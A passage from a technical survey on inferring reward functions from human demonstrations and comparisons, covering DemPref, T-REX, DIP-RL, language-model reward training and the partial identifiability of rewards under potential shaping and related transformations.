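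The follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asks whether the demonstrations should come before or after the questions. Its theorem says that putting them first gives at least as much information about the reward. The proof uses information gain, written here as $I(w; \cdot)$. Let $q^*$ be the answers to questions chosen after seeing the demonstrations, and $\tilde q$ the answers to questions chosen without them. Then

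$$I(w; \mathcal{D}, q^*) = I(w; \mathcal{D}) + I(w; q^* \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\ge\; I(w; \mathcal{D}) + I(w; \tilde q \mid \mathcal{D}) = I(w; \tilde q, \mathcal{D}).$$

Demonstrations provide the same information whether they come before or after the comparisons, because the person does not adapt them to what the robot has already learned. The robot chooses its comparison questions based on what it has learned, so it should choose them after seeing the demonstrations.

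Demonstrations can change which question is most informative. In the three-room example, with the three candidate rewards from the start of this section and no demonstrations, the most informative question is "A or B?", which provides 0.35 bits of information. Ten visits to A nearly rule out the third candidate, and the same question then provides only 0.03 bits. A robot that had seen those visits would instead ask "B or C?", which provides 0.16 bits.

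For a single question, the inequality follows directly from how the robot chooses. It is less certain for a series of questions, because DemPref picks the best next question each time, which does not always produce the best series. The same paper acknowledges that choosing questions this way by information gain has no theoretical guarantee. The theorem is therefore best read as a strong reason to put demonstrations first, though there may be exceptions when there are many questions.

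The simulations agree with the theorem. For 100 random reward functions in each of four environments, the researchers compared asking 15 questions after one demonstration with asking 15 before it. Putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly. Leaving it out made a much larger difference, especially when there were few questions.

Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm, which had to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained the arm twice, once using Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that both methods would learn about equally well from a simulated user. The robot then performed the task in a changed setting.

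Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for how well the robot did the task (p = 0.02) and as a system they would use again (p = 0.02). With demonstrations alone, the robot often did not reach for the goal. Bayesian IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test setting the block was closer than in training, so staying away from it earned more reward under the learned function than reaching the goal.

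Participants did not find DemPref easier to use (p = 0.297). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. The study had no group that answered questions without giving a demonstration, so with real people it shows only the benefit of adding comparisons to demonstrations. The evidence for adding demonstrations to comparisons comes from simulated users.

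### Ranking the demonstrations

Both of these systems treat a demonstration as evidence of what the person wants. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* presents *Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation* (T-REX), which needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best but does not assume that any of them is good. T-REX uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward function that gives better demonstrations a higher total reward. It drops the demonstration factor from the joint likelihood and uses demonstrations only as the items to compare.

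The ranking can let the learned policy outperform the demonstrator. For example, a person might only ever enter rooms B and C, and rank the visits to B higher. IRL would infer that B is the best room, while T-REX would infer only that B is better than C. If the reward network treats the three rooms as unrelated, the ranking gives no information about A. But if the rooms differ in brightness, with A brightest and C darkest, the network may learn to assign higher reward to brighter rooms, and a policy trained on that reward will go to A. This extrapolation is a guess, and it works only if the person cares about brightness or something correlated with it.

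For the Atari tests, the researchers collected 12 demonstrations per game from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network, so for most games they cut 6,000 pairs of fragments from the demonstrations. Each fragment is given the rank of its demonstration, which makes some labels wrong, since a bad game can contain good moments. They blacked out the score on the screen. They then trained a policy on the finished reward function without more feedback.

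The table compares T-REX's results with the best demonstration and with two methods that do not use rankings: GAIL and a form of behavioural cloning that, like T-REX, learns without access to the demonstrator's actions.

| | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
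| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score on four of them. These scores are the best averages from three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The baselines don't use rankings, but they also differ from T-REX in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap in scores to the rankings.

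The researchers also compared the learned reward with the true score on play much better than any demonstration. On five games, the learned reward continued to rise with the score. Extrapolation worked less well on the other three, Pong, Hero and Qbert. The Pong demonstrations were all losses, and the learned reward was higher for long matches that neither side clearly wins, probably because the better losses lasted longer. On Hero, the policy scored nothing. On Qbert, the policy had its highest score relative to the demonstrations even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

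Rankings from people are less reliable than rankings by score. When online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, their majority judgements agreed with the true order in 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated up to about 15 percent of pairs being ranked incorrectly. The researchers also tried ranking demonstrations by time, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. In most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking.

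The demonstrations in these tests came from programs. When T-REX was instead trained on correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it outscored the best recording on Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

### Comparisons that nobody made

Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) extended the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues in *DIP-RL*, which uses no human comparisons. It pairs fragments of human demonstrations with fragments of the agent's own behaviour, always labels the demonstration as better, and trains a reward function on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry model. It also mixes the demonstrations into the agent's training data and uses them to train an autoencoder for the game's images.

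Pukdee and colleagues' result for items from two independent sources implies that the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrator produces an item to how often the agent does. In the three-room example, an agent that chooses at random therefore gets exactly the rewards that AIRL gives it. In this simple case, DIP-RL's comparisons are another way to train a discriminator.

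They also have the same weakness once the agent improves. If the agent gets better than the demonstrator and always enters A, the only informative pairs are those in which the demonstrator went to B or C by mistake. These pairs rank the mistake above A, so they penalise the agent for correctly entering A. Keeping old fragments of the agent's behaviour in the data reduces the problem. Ibarz and colleagues avoided it by labelling only clips from the start of training, when the agent was still weak.

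Novoseller and colleagues tested DIP-RL on one Minecraft task, in which an agent collects wood by hitting trees. DIP-RL received 25 human demonstrations and trained for 800,000 steps, starting each episode from the same place. In its best episode it collected the maximum of four logs, as the human players always did. Averaged over training, DIP-RL collected about 2.5 times as many logs as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward but no demonstrations.

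Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL), a simpler method that doesn't learn a reward function, collected on average 13.8 percent more logs per episode than DIP-RL. SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step by the agent a reward of 0. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL may be less stable because its reward keeps changing. They did not test DIP-RL without the inferred comparisons, so it is unclear whether the learned reward contributed anything beyond the other two uses of the demonstrations. They also report that an earlier team, which used the same kind of labels in a Minecraft competition, found no significant improvement from the resulting reward.

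Comparisons inferred from demonstrations add no evidence about the person's goal beyond what the demonstrations already provide. Twenty-five demonstrations can produce thousands of labelled pairs, but multiplying those pairs into the joint likelihood as if they were independent answers would make the posterior far too confident.

### Language models

Developers commonly train language models on both kinds of data, but in separate stages. A demonstration is a person's written answer to a prompt, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of behavioural cloning, the model learns to make the written answers more probable. Developers then train a separate reward model on the comparisons alone, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn more of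 this reward, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

In this arrangement, the demonstrations shape the policy but not the reward, as in the basic version of the system that Ibarz and colleagues built. In the three-room example, suppose the policy has learned from ten demonstrations to enter A, and the reward model is trained only on the three comparisons that favour B over C. If all its rewards start at zero, one gradient step of size 1 changes them to 0 for A, 1.5 for B and −1.5 for C. The reward model ranks B first because none of its comparisons include A. Training the policy on this reward moves it away from the room that the person demonstrated, and only the penalty for moving too far limits this shift.

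The problem is usually milder in practice because people often compare answers from the fine-tuned model, many of which resemble the demonstrated ones. But the reward model still has no direct information about the demonstrated answers, and the more the policy changes in the final stage, the more it depends on the reward model alone.

The alternative is to fit one reward to everything. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the logarithm of the joint likelihood is

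$$\sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}} \Bigl[r(x,y) - \log \sum_{y'} \exp r(x,y')\Bigr] + \sum_{(x,\, y_1 \succ y_2) \in \mathcal{C}} \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\bigr)},$$

with both values of $\beta$ set to 1. In the three-room example, the first gradient step now gives 6.67 for A, −1.83 for B and −4.83 for C, which is the intended order. The demonstrations put A first, and the comparisons put B above C.

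The drawback is the sum over $y'$, which covers every possible answer to the prompt. As in other forms of IRL, a program can estimate its gradient from the current policy's behaviour, but the policy then has to produce new text throughout reward training, whereas an ordinary reward model can train on a fixed set of comparisons. The method also shares the weakness of DIP-RL. If the model already writes better answers than the demonstrators, this part of the gradient still raises the reward of the demonstrated answers and lowers that of the generated ones, and the comparisons have to correct it.

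A theoretical argument also supports learning a reward from the written answers. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that supervised fine-tuning tries to reproduce how often the expert gives each answer, although a user needs only one correct answer. The way the expert chooses among correct answers can be much more complicated than the rule for what is correct. If a question has ten correct answers and the expert picks evenly from some subset of them, that subset could be any of 1,023. For two such questions there are more than a million combinations, all consistent with the same reward function.

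Joshi and colleagues therefore compare the assumption that the expert's policy belongs to a small known class with the assumption that the reward does. They show that the assumption about the reward is strictly weaker if the expert always answers correctly. Choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable can fail under this weaker assumption. Their method succeeds with a number of demonstrations that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. This agrees with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's conclusion that IRL has the advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy.

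The guarantee is hard to apply to large networks. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32 \text{ billion}}$ functions, and the logarithm of that number is in the billions. The argument also covers only demonstrations. Correct answers show what deserves a high reward, but not that an answer nobody wrote is wrong. A comparison that such an answer loses is evidence that it is wrong, which is a reason to fit the reward to both demonstrations and comparisons.

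### When one source misleads the other

The joint likelihood resolves conflicts between demonstrations and comparisons according to the two values of $\beta$, so it can resolve them badly if those values are wrong. Suppose the third candidate (0, 2, 1) is the true reward, so B is best, but the person enters A ten times because its door is nearest. The person still prefers B when asked to choose between A and B. Each such answer multiplies the odds of the true reward over (2, 1, 0) by about 3.3. It takes 17 of these answers to outweigh the ten demonstrations with $\beta_D = 1$, but four with $\beta_D = 0.2$.

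For DemPref, Palan and colleagues kept $\beta_D$ low, using 0.02 by default and 0.2 only when a program supplied the best available trajectory as the demonstration. Even so, more demonstrations did not always help. In the simulated robot-arm task, starting with three demonstrations was better than starting with none but worse than starting with one. The researchers attribute this to low-quality demonstrations, which concentrated the initial distribution in the wrong place, leaving more to correct through questions. They recommend using a single demonstration as the most reliable choice.

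Skilled demonstrations can also mislead. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drive themselves. In that case, better driving data would only increase confidence in the wrong reward, while comparing examples of the car's behavior would let people show how they want it to drive.

Ibarz and colleagues found that poor demonstrations hurt performance in two games. On Enduro, the human player was relatively weak, and adding the demonstrations lowered the score. On Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them, which the human players did not do. The automatic labels still ranked their play above the agent's, and performance fell. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* similarly criticises the margin loss in Ibarz and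 colleagues' system because it keeps favouring the demonstrator's actions even after the comparisons have shown that others are better.

Training a policy on a reward learned from comparisons can also undo what it learned from demonstrations. In the game Private Eye, imitation alone did better than imitation followed by this training, unless the reward network also learned from labels generated automatically from the demonstrations.

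In most games, people's answers worked about as well as the program's, but they were clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage progress, but their preferences created places where the agent could collect reward by repeating the same useless movement. On Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators also marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not penalise. This disagreement is an error if the score is the intended reward, but not if the annotators want the character to survive.

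Demonstrations and comparisons can conflict because they come from different people. One person may demonstrate a fast route while another prefers safe ones, and a single reward fitted to both may describe neither person. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) address this by learning a separate reward for each value, along with weights for how much each agent cares about it. They adapt algorithms for both comparisons and demonstrations and test them in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values are correlated, which makes an agent's weights harder to learn. If the safest route is usually also the fastest, choosing it reveals little about whether the agent cares more about safety or speed.

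## Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

More data will eventually show whether someone prefers room B to room C, but some differences between reward functions never show up in a given kind of data, however much of it we collect. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*. Skalse and colleagues worked out which differences cannot be identified from the most common kinds of demonstrations and comparisons.

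### Potential shaping

Consider a chain of three states: start, middle and goal. The first step earns 0 and reaching the goal earns 1, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Now give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and change the reward of every step to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the middle state and 0 at the other two. The first reward then changes from 0 to $0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0 = 0.45$, and the second changes from 1 to $1 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The return is still $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, because the agent gains 0.45 for entering the middle state and loses 0.5 for leaving it, which is also 0.45 after discounting.

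This change is called *potential shaping*. The bonuses and repayments cancel along any trajectory, leaving $G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0)$. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting state therefore shift by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages do not change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

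Terminal states must have a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, giving every state the same potential $k$ adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward. A constant shift is therefore harmless in such a task, unlike in the games discussed earlier, which can end. In the three-room example, every episode has one step, and a potential of −1 at the start turns (2, 1, 0) into (3, 2, 1). This is why no number of visits could separate those two rewards.

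### Data as a function of the reward

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. For demonstrations, the output is a policy or a distribution of trajectories. For comparisons, it is the probability of each answer. The ambiguity of the source is the set of reward functions that give the same output as the intended one. This definition assumes unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as modeled, so it describes a best case.

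We can also treat a use of the reward as a function $g$. If $g(R)$ is the set of optimal policies for $R$, the ambiguity is harmless whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ implies $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Similarly, one data source is at least as informative as another if every pair of rewards that is indistinguishable under the first is also indistinguishable under the second. An algorithm can't recover information that an earlier step has lost, so one that works from a Q-function, for example, inherits all the ambiguity of the Q-function.

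The results describe ambiguity in terms of these changes to the reward:

- *Potential shaping*, as above. Some data sources hide it only if every starting state has the same potential.
- *$S'$-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to two next states with equal probability and earns 1 either way, we could change the rewards to 2 and 0.
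- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A *zero-preserving monotonic transformation* keeps the rewards in the same order and keeps zero at zero, but can change the sizes. It might turn 0, 1 and 3 into 0, 1 and 1.5.
- An *optimality-preserving transformation* is any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state.
- A *mask* lets some rewards vary freely. It may cover *impossible* steps, which the environment never produces, or *unreachable* steps, which the agent can never get to from a starting state.

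In the table, "noisy" means that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, and "noiseless" means that the person always picks the option with the higher return. A full trajectory begins in a starting state, while a fragment can begin anywhere.

| Data source | Changes the data cannot reveal | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
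| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Mask of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal starting potentials, mask of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, mask of impossible steps; in some environments, any zero-preserving monotonic transformation | Not always |
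| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | At least shaping with equal starting potentials, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable steps; full list unknown | Not always |
| Noiseless choices between gambles over full trajectories | Shaping with equal starting potentials, positive scaling, mask of unreachable steps | Yes |

### What demonstrations leave open

An optimal policy reveals which actions are best, but not by how much. To construct another reward with the same optimal policy, choose any value $\Psi(s)$ for each state and then choose rewards that satisfy

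$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for them. In the three-room example, setting $\Psi$ to 2 at the start gives room A a reward of 2 and lets B and C have any rewards below 2.

This result assumes that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so an action that never appears must be worse. That assumption rules out the all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell had to exclude by other means. If the demonstrator never takes some of the optimal actions, the inferred reward will treat those actions as inferior, but it will not make a bad action optimal. Recorded trajectories also barely constrain the reward in states that the optimal policy never visits. The reward there only has to be low enough that a detour into those states is not worthwhile.

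A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is:

$$A_\star(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

Under the intended reward, an error-prone demonstrator visits the three rooms with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which the formula converts to advantages of 0, −1 and −2. Unlimited data from this demonstrator would therefore distinguish the intended reward from its rival (2, 0, 1), but no amount of data from a demonstrator who always enters A would do so.

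To see why shaping and redistribution are the only changes left, take two rewards with the same optimal advantages. In each state, their Q-functions differ by a single number $\Phi(s)$, the same for every action. Shaping one reward by $\Phi$ makes the Q-functions equal. A Q-function determines the average reward of each action, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s')] = Q_\star(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_\star(s')].$$

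Any remaining difference must be in how the average is divided among the outcomes, which is $S'$-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for maximal causal entropy policies.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a reward that differs from the demonstrator's true preferences can be acceptable for imitating behaviour, but not for understanding those preferences. Even for training a policy, a reward with the right optimal policy may not be enough, because reinforcement learning often falls short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

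### Why noisy answers reveal more

If someone always chooses the option with the higher return, we can learn the order of the returns from their answers, but not the distances between them. When outcomes are random, the order may not be enough to determine the best action. Suppose a safe action earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it averages 1.5. If we replace the 3 with 1.5, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the risky action averages only 0.75, so the safe action is better. A person who never makes a mistake gives the same answers under both rewards, so we can't tell from those answers which action is better.

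Boltzmann-rational mistakes reveal the distances. With $\beta = 1$, a person chooses an outcome worth 3 over one worth 1 about 88 percent of the time, but an outcome worth 1.5 over one worth 1 only 62 percent of the time. Comparing fragments of different lengths gives even more information. If $p$ is the probability of preferring a single step to an empty fragment, which has a return of zero, the step's reward is

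$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

We can therefore recover the reward of every step separately, including any shaping. In the three-state chain, the original rewards predict that a person will prefer the second step to the first 73 percent of the time, while the shaped rewards predict 51 percent. Comparisons of full trajectories tell us less because shaping changes the return only by the potential of the starting state, which cancels if all starting states have the same potential.

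Researchers do not normally ask people to compare a one-step fragment with an empty one, and Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on fragment length to future work. If the two fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the answers cannot reveal the constant.

Inferring the distance between rewards from a person's mistakes also depends on the exact form of the noise. If someone presses the wrong key one time in ten, however far apart the options are, their choices reveal only the order of the options. Even two smooth noise models can imply different distances. Suppose a person chooses option X over nothing 73.1 percent of the time and option Y over nothing 99.3 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, Y is worth five times as much as X. If each option's perceived value instead varies with Gaussian noise of a fixed size,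 the same percentages make Y worth about four times as much. A 22 percent chance of Y is then worth about 1.1 times as much as X under the first model and 0.9 times as much under the second, so the same answers lead to different recommended actions.

Choices between gambles avoid this difficulty. If a person who never makes mistakes prefers an even chance of 3 or 0 to a certain 1, the choice shows that the difference in value between 3 and 1 is larger than the difference between 1 and 0. Enough such choices determine the reward function up to positive scaling, potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and the rewards of unreachable steps.

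### When a second kind of data helps

Skalse and colleagues call two data sources *incomparable* if each can distinguish some pair of rewards that the other cannot. They prove that combining two incomparable sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either source alone, because the combined data can distinguish every pair that at least one of the sources can.

We can work out from the earlier results which demonstrations and comparisons are incomparable. In the table below, we assume that demonstrations are recorded trajectories, so they give no information about unreachable states, and that some actions are better than others.

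| | Optimal demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments or full trajectories | Demonstrations add nothing | Demonstrations add nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Incomparable in some random environments | Incomparable |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | Incomparable in some random environments | Incomparable if the environment is random or has several starting states |

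The safe and risky actions illustrate the middle column. Noiseless comparisons could not determine whether the good outcome was worth 3 or 1.5, but a single optimal demonstration of the risky action rules out 1.5. In the right-hand column, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations can determine the scale of the reward, but only if $\beta$ is known. Noiseless comparisons cannot determine the scale, but they can detect redistribution and at least some shaping, which the demonstrations cannot.

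As the top row shows, unlimited noisy comparisons of every possible pair of fragments determine the reward for every step that can occur, so in theory there is no reason to add demonstrations. In the three-room example from the previous section, the two kinds of data complemented each other because both were so limited. Either unlimited visits from a Boltzmann-rational person or unlimited comparisons that also included A would have been enough.

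The main reasons to mix demonstrations and comparisons are therefore limited data and human error. If two options differ by 10 in reward and $\beta = 1$, only about one answer in 22,000 favours the worse option. A realistic dataset would contain no such answers, so it would show that one option is much better but not how much better, almost as if the person made no mistakes. Questions about options in between would help, but only if the agent produces suitable fragments. Demonstrations can help it do so, as Ibarz and colleagues found in Atari games. People also make different mistakes in demonstrations than in comparisons, so one source may correct the other.

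### Using the reward in a new environment

In the environment where the data come from, most of this ambiguity does not affect the optimal policy. If the environment changes, it can matter a great deal. Suppose an action leads to a wet or a dry floor with equal probability, and the intended reward is 1 in both cases. Demonstrations reveal at most the action's average reward, so a reward of −54 for wet and 56 for dry would fit just as well. If the probability of a wet floor rises to 60 percent, the intended average is still 1, but the alternative gives

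$$0.6 \times (-54) + 0.4 \times 56 = -10.$$

We can obtain any other average in the same way. The two unknown rewards must satisfy two equations, one for the average in the old environment and one for the average in the new, and these have a solution whenever the probabilities differ. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every state and action whose transition probabilities change, some reward that fits the original data gives any average we choose in the new environment. The theorem applies to any data computed from a Q-function, which includes optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy demonstrations.

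A learning algorithm need not choose such an extreme reward, and a neural network that gives similar rewards to similar states probably would not, although the demonstrations would not rule it out. The theorem also allows rewards of any size, and smaller changes in the probabilities require larger rewards to produce the same error. If we limited all rewards in the example to between −10 and 10, the new average would lie between −0.8 and 2.8.

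Noisy comparisons of fragments do not have this weakness. A person comparing the wet and dry outcomes would choose each about half the time under the intended reward, but would almost always choose dry if the rewards were −54 and 56. The reward learned from these comparisons carries over to the new environment as long as every step possible there was also possible in the old one. This is a reason to collect comparisons even if demonstrations are enough to train a good policy in the original environment.

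The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, it cannot be redistributed across next states, and the Q-function determines it exactly. Designers can rewrite a task in this form by adding states that record what just happened, but the data may not include those states. Treating the intended reward as independent of the next state is therefore a substantive assumption about the person.

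Removing the next state also changes the effect of shaping. According to Kang, two rewards of the form $R(s,a)$ produce the same maximal causal entropy policy exactly when they differ by

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$$

for some function $\Phi$. The average is over the old environment's transitions, so the formula may no longer describe shaping when those transitions change.

For example, suppose going through the right door gives a reward of 1 and going through the left door gives 0. The left door leads to a corridor with a potential of 10, and all other states have a potential of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaped reward is 9 for going left and −10 for the next step in the corridor, so after discounting, the return from going left is still zero. If the left door later leads somewhere else, a reward attached to the action still gives 9 for going left, but the agent never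 enters the corridor and so never receives the −10. It therefore goes left, even though going right is still better. A reward that depends on the next state gives the bonus only when the agent arrives in the corridor, so the agent gets no bonus if the door leads elsewhere. Shaping in this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any environment with the same discount rate.

### More environments, or one known reward

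The calculation behind the transfer theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to observe choices in more than one environment. If we observe people's choices when the chance of a wet floor is 50 percent and again when it is 60 percent, we learn the action's average reward in each environment, relative to some fixed alternative. This gives two equations for the two unknown rewards, and −54 and 56 do not satisfy both. Similarly, if we watched someone after the left door has changed, we would see that they still go right, which rules out the shaped reward.

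Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) both found that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider this a promising direction because most data sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within a single environment. The number of environments needed could be a practical obstacle. If an action has ten possible outcomes, we would need ten environments with sufficiently different outcome probabilities to determine each outcome's reward.

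Economists usually stay in one environment and assume that they already know part of the reward. In an approach that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), each state has an *anchor action* $a_s$ with a known reward, which we can set to zero. For a study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, whose cost was part of the model. With $\beta = 1$, the maximal causal entropy policy then satisfies

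$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a_s}[V(s')] - \log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

This equation has only one solution for $V$. Adding $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to $V(s)$ gives the Q-value of each action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state gives its reward. In the three-room example, suppose we know that C earns 0. C is chosen with probability 0.09, so the value of the start is $-\log 0.09$, or about 2.41. Adding the logarithm of each of the other two probabilities to this value gives 2 for A and 1 for B, the intended rewards.

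Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. A wrong anchor is harmless in the original environment because the resulting reward still produces the same policy. But if the anchor's true reward varies between states in ways we have not allowed for, the error enters the learned reward as shaping attached to actions, and the policy may be wrong in a new environment.

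### Keeping the whole set

Another response is to describe every reward that fits instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators. A reward is *feasible* if each demonstrator's regret under it is no greater than the upper bound given for that demonstrator. These constraints are linear, so a linear program can search the set of feasible rewards. To make regrets comparable, Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that they are never negative and add up to 1.

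In the three-room example, the scaled intended reward is about (0.67, 0.33, 0). Under this reward, someone who enters the rooms with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 loses about 0.13 per visit compared with always entering A. With a bound of 0.14, the intended reward is feasible, while the rival, with a regret of 0.17, is not. However, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is also feasible, and it makes A the worst room. The method uses only the bound on the person's loss, so it ignores evidence about the form of the mistakes, which a Boltzmann model would use.

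Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards that fit the data but never enlarge it. Suppose the first person always enters A, so (1, 0, 0) fits perfectly. A second person who always enters B and loses at most 0.5 per visit rules it out. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always shrinks the set if that person spends enough time on actions no earlier demonstrator tried and their regret has a tight enough bound. How tight the bound must be depends on how many state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators covered.

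They also bound how badly the truly optimal policy can perform under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small allowed regret. Another can be small even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' constraints together exclude the misleading rewards. In specially constructed cases, maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error even as the first bound approaches zero.

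The guarantees hold only if the stated regret bounds are true. A bound that is too low can exclude the intended reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. A constant reward gives everyone zero regret, so no amount of this data can exclude it. Kim and colleagues therefore add further criteria for choosing a reward from the feasible set.

### Choosing the simplest reward

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose by simplicity. They study tasks of fixed length in which the reward may change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. For a known maximum-entropy policy, every choice of state values $\nu_t(s)$ produces exactly one reward that explains it:

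$$r_t(s,a) = \log\pi_t(a\mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')],$$

with a value of zero after the final step. One way to choose among these rewards is to assume that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, keeping the same reward for as long as some reward can explain the policy. When none can, it starts a new interval. Extending each interval as far back as possible never creates an extra change, so the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of changes, and it does so in polynomial time.

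Alternatively, we can assume that the rewards at different times are combinations of a few unknown features. If we put the reward for each time step in its own column of a matrix, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising rank is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues use an easier convex approximation.

Both methods need the intended reward to be simple in the way they assume. Even then, several rewards may fit equally well within an interval, and the first algorithm picks one arbitrarily. If a person's goals change often, preferring fewer changes can hide this.

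### Anchors for more flexible comparison models

Letting people give more kinds of answers can also leave more of the reward undetermined. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Their model gives each trajectory a separate return for each objective. They note that a constant shift is the only ambiguity in the returns when there is a single objective. Having several objectives adds other ambiguities, because the probability of each answer in their model depends only on the sum and spread of the differences across objectives. For example, swapping all the speed values with the safety values leaves every prediction unchanged.

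*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. The Bradley–Terry model determines the reward only up to an added constant. If every pair contains two answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, because it cancels within each pair. The best answer to each prompt stays the same, but rewards for answers to different prompts cannot be meaningfully compared.

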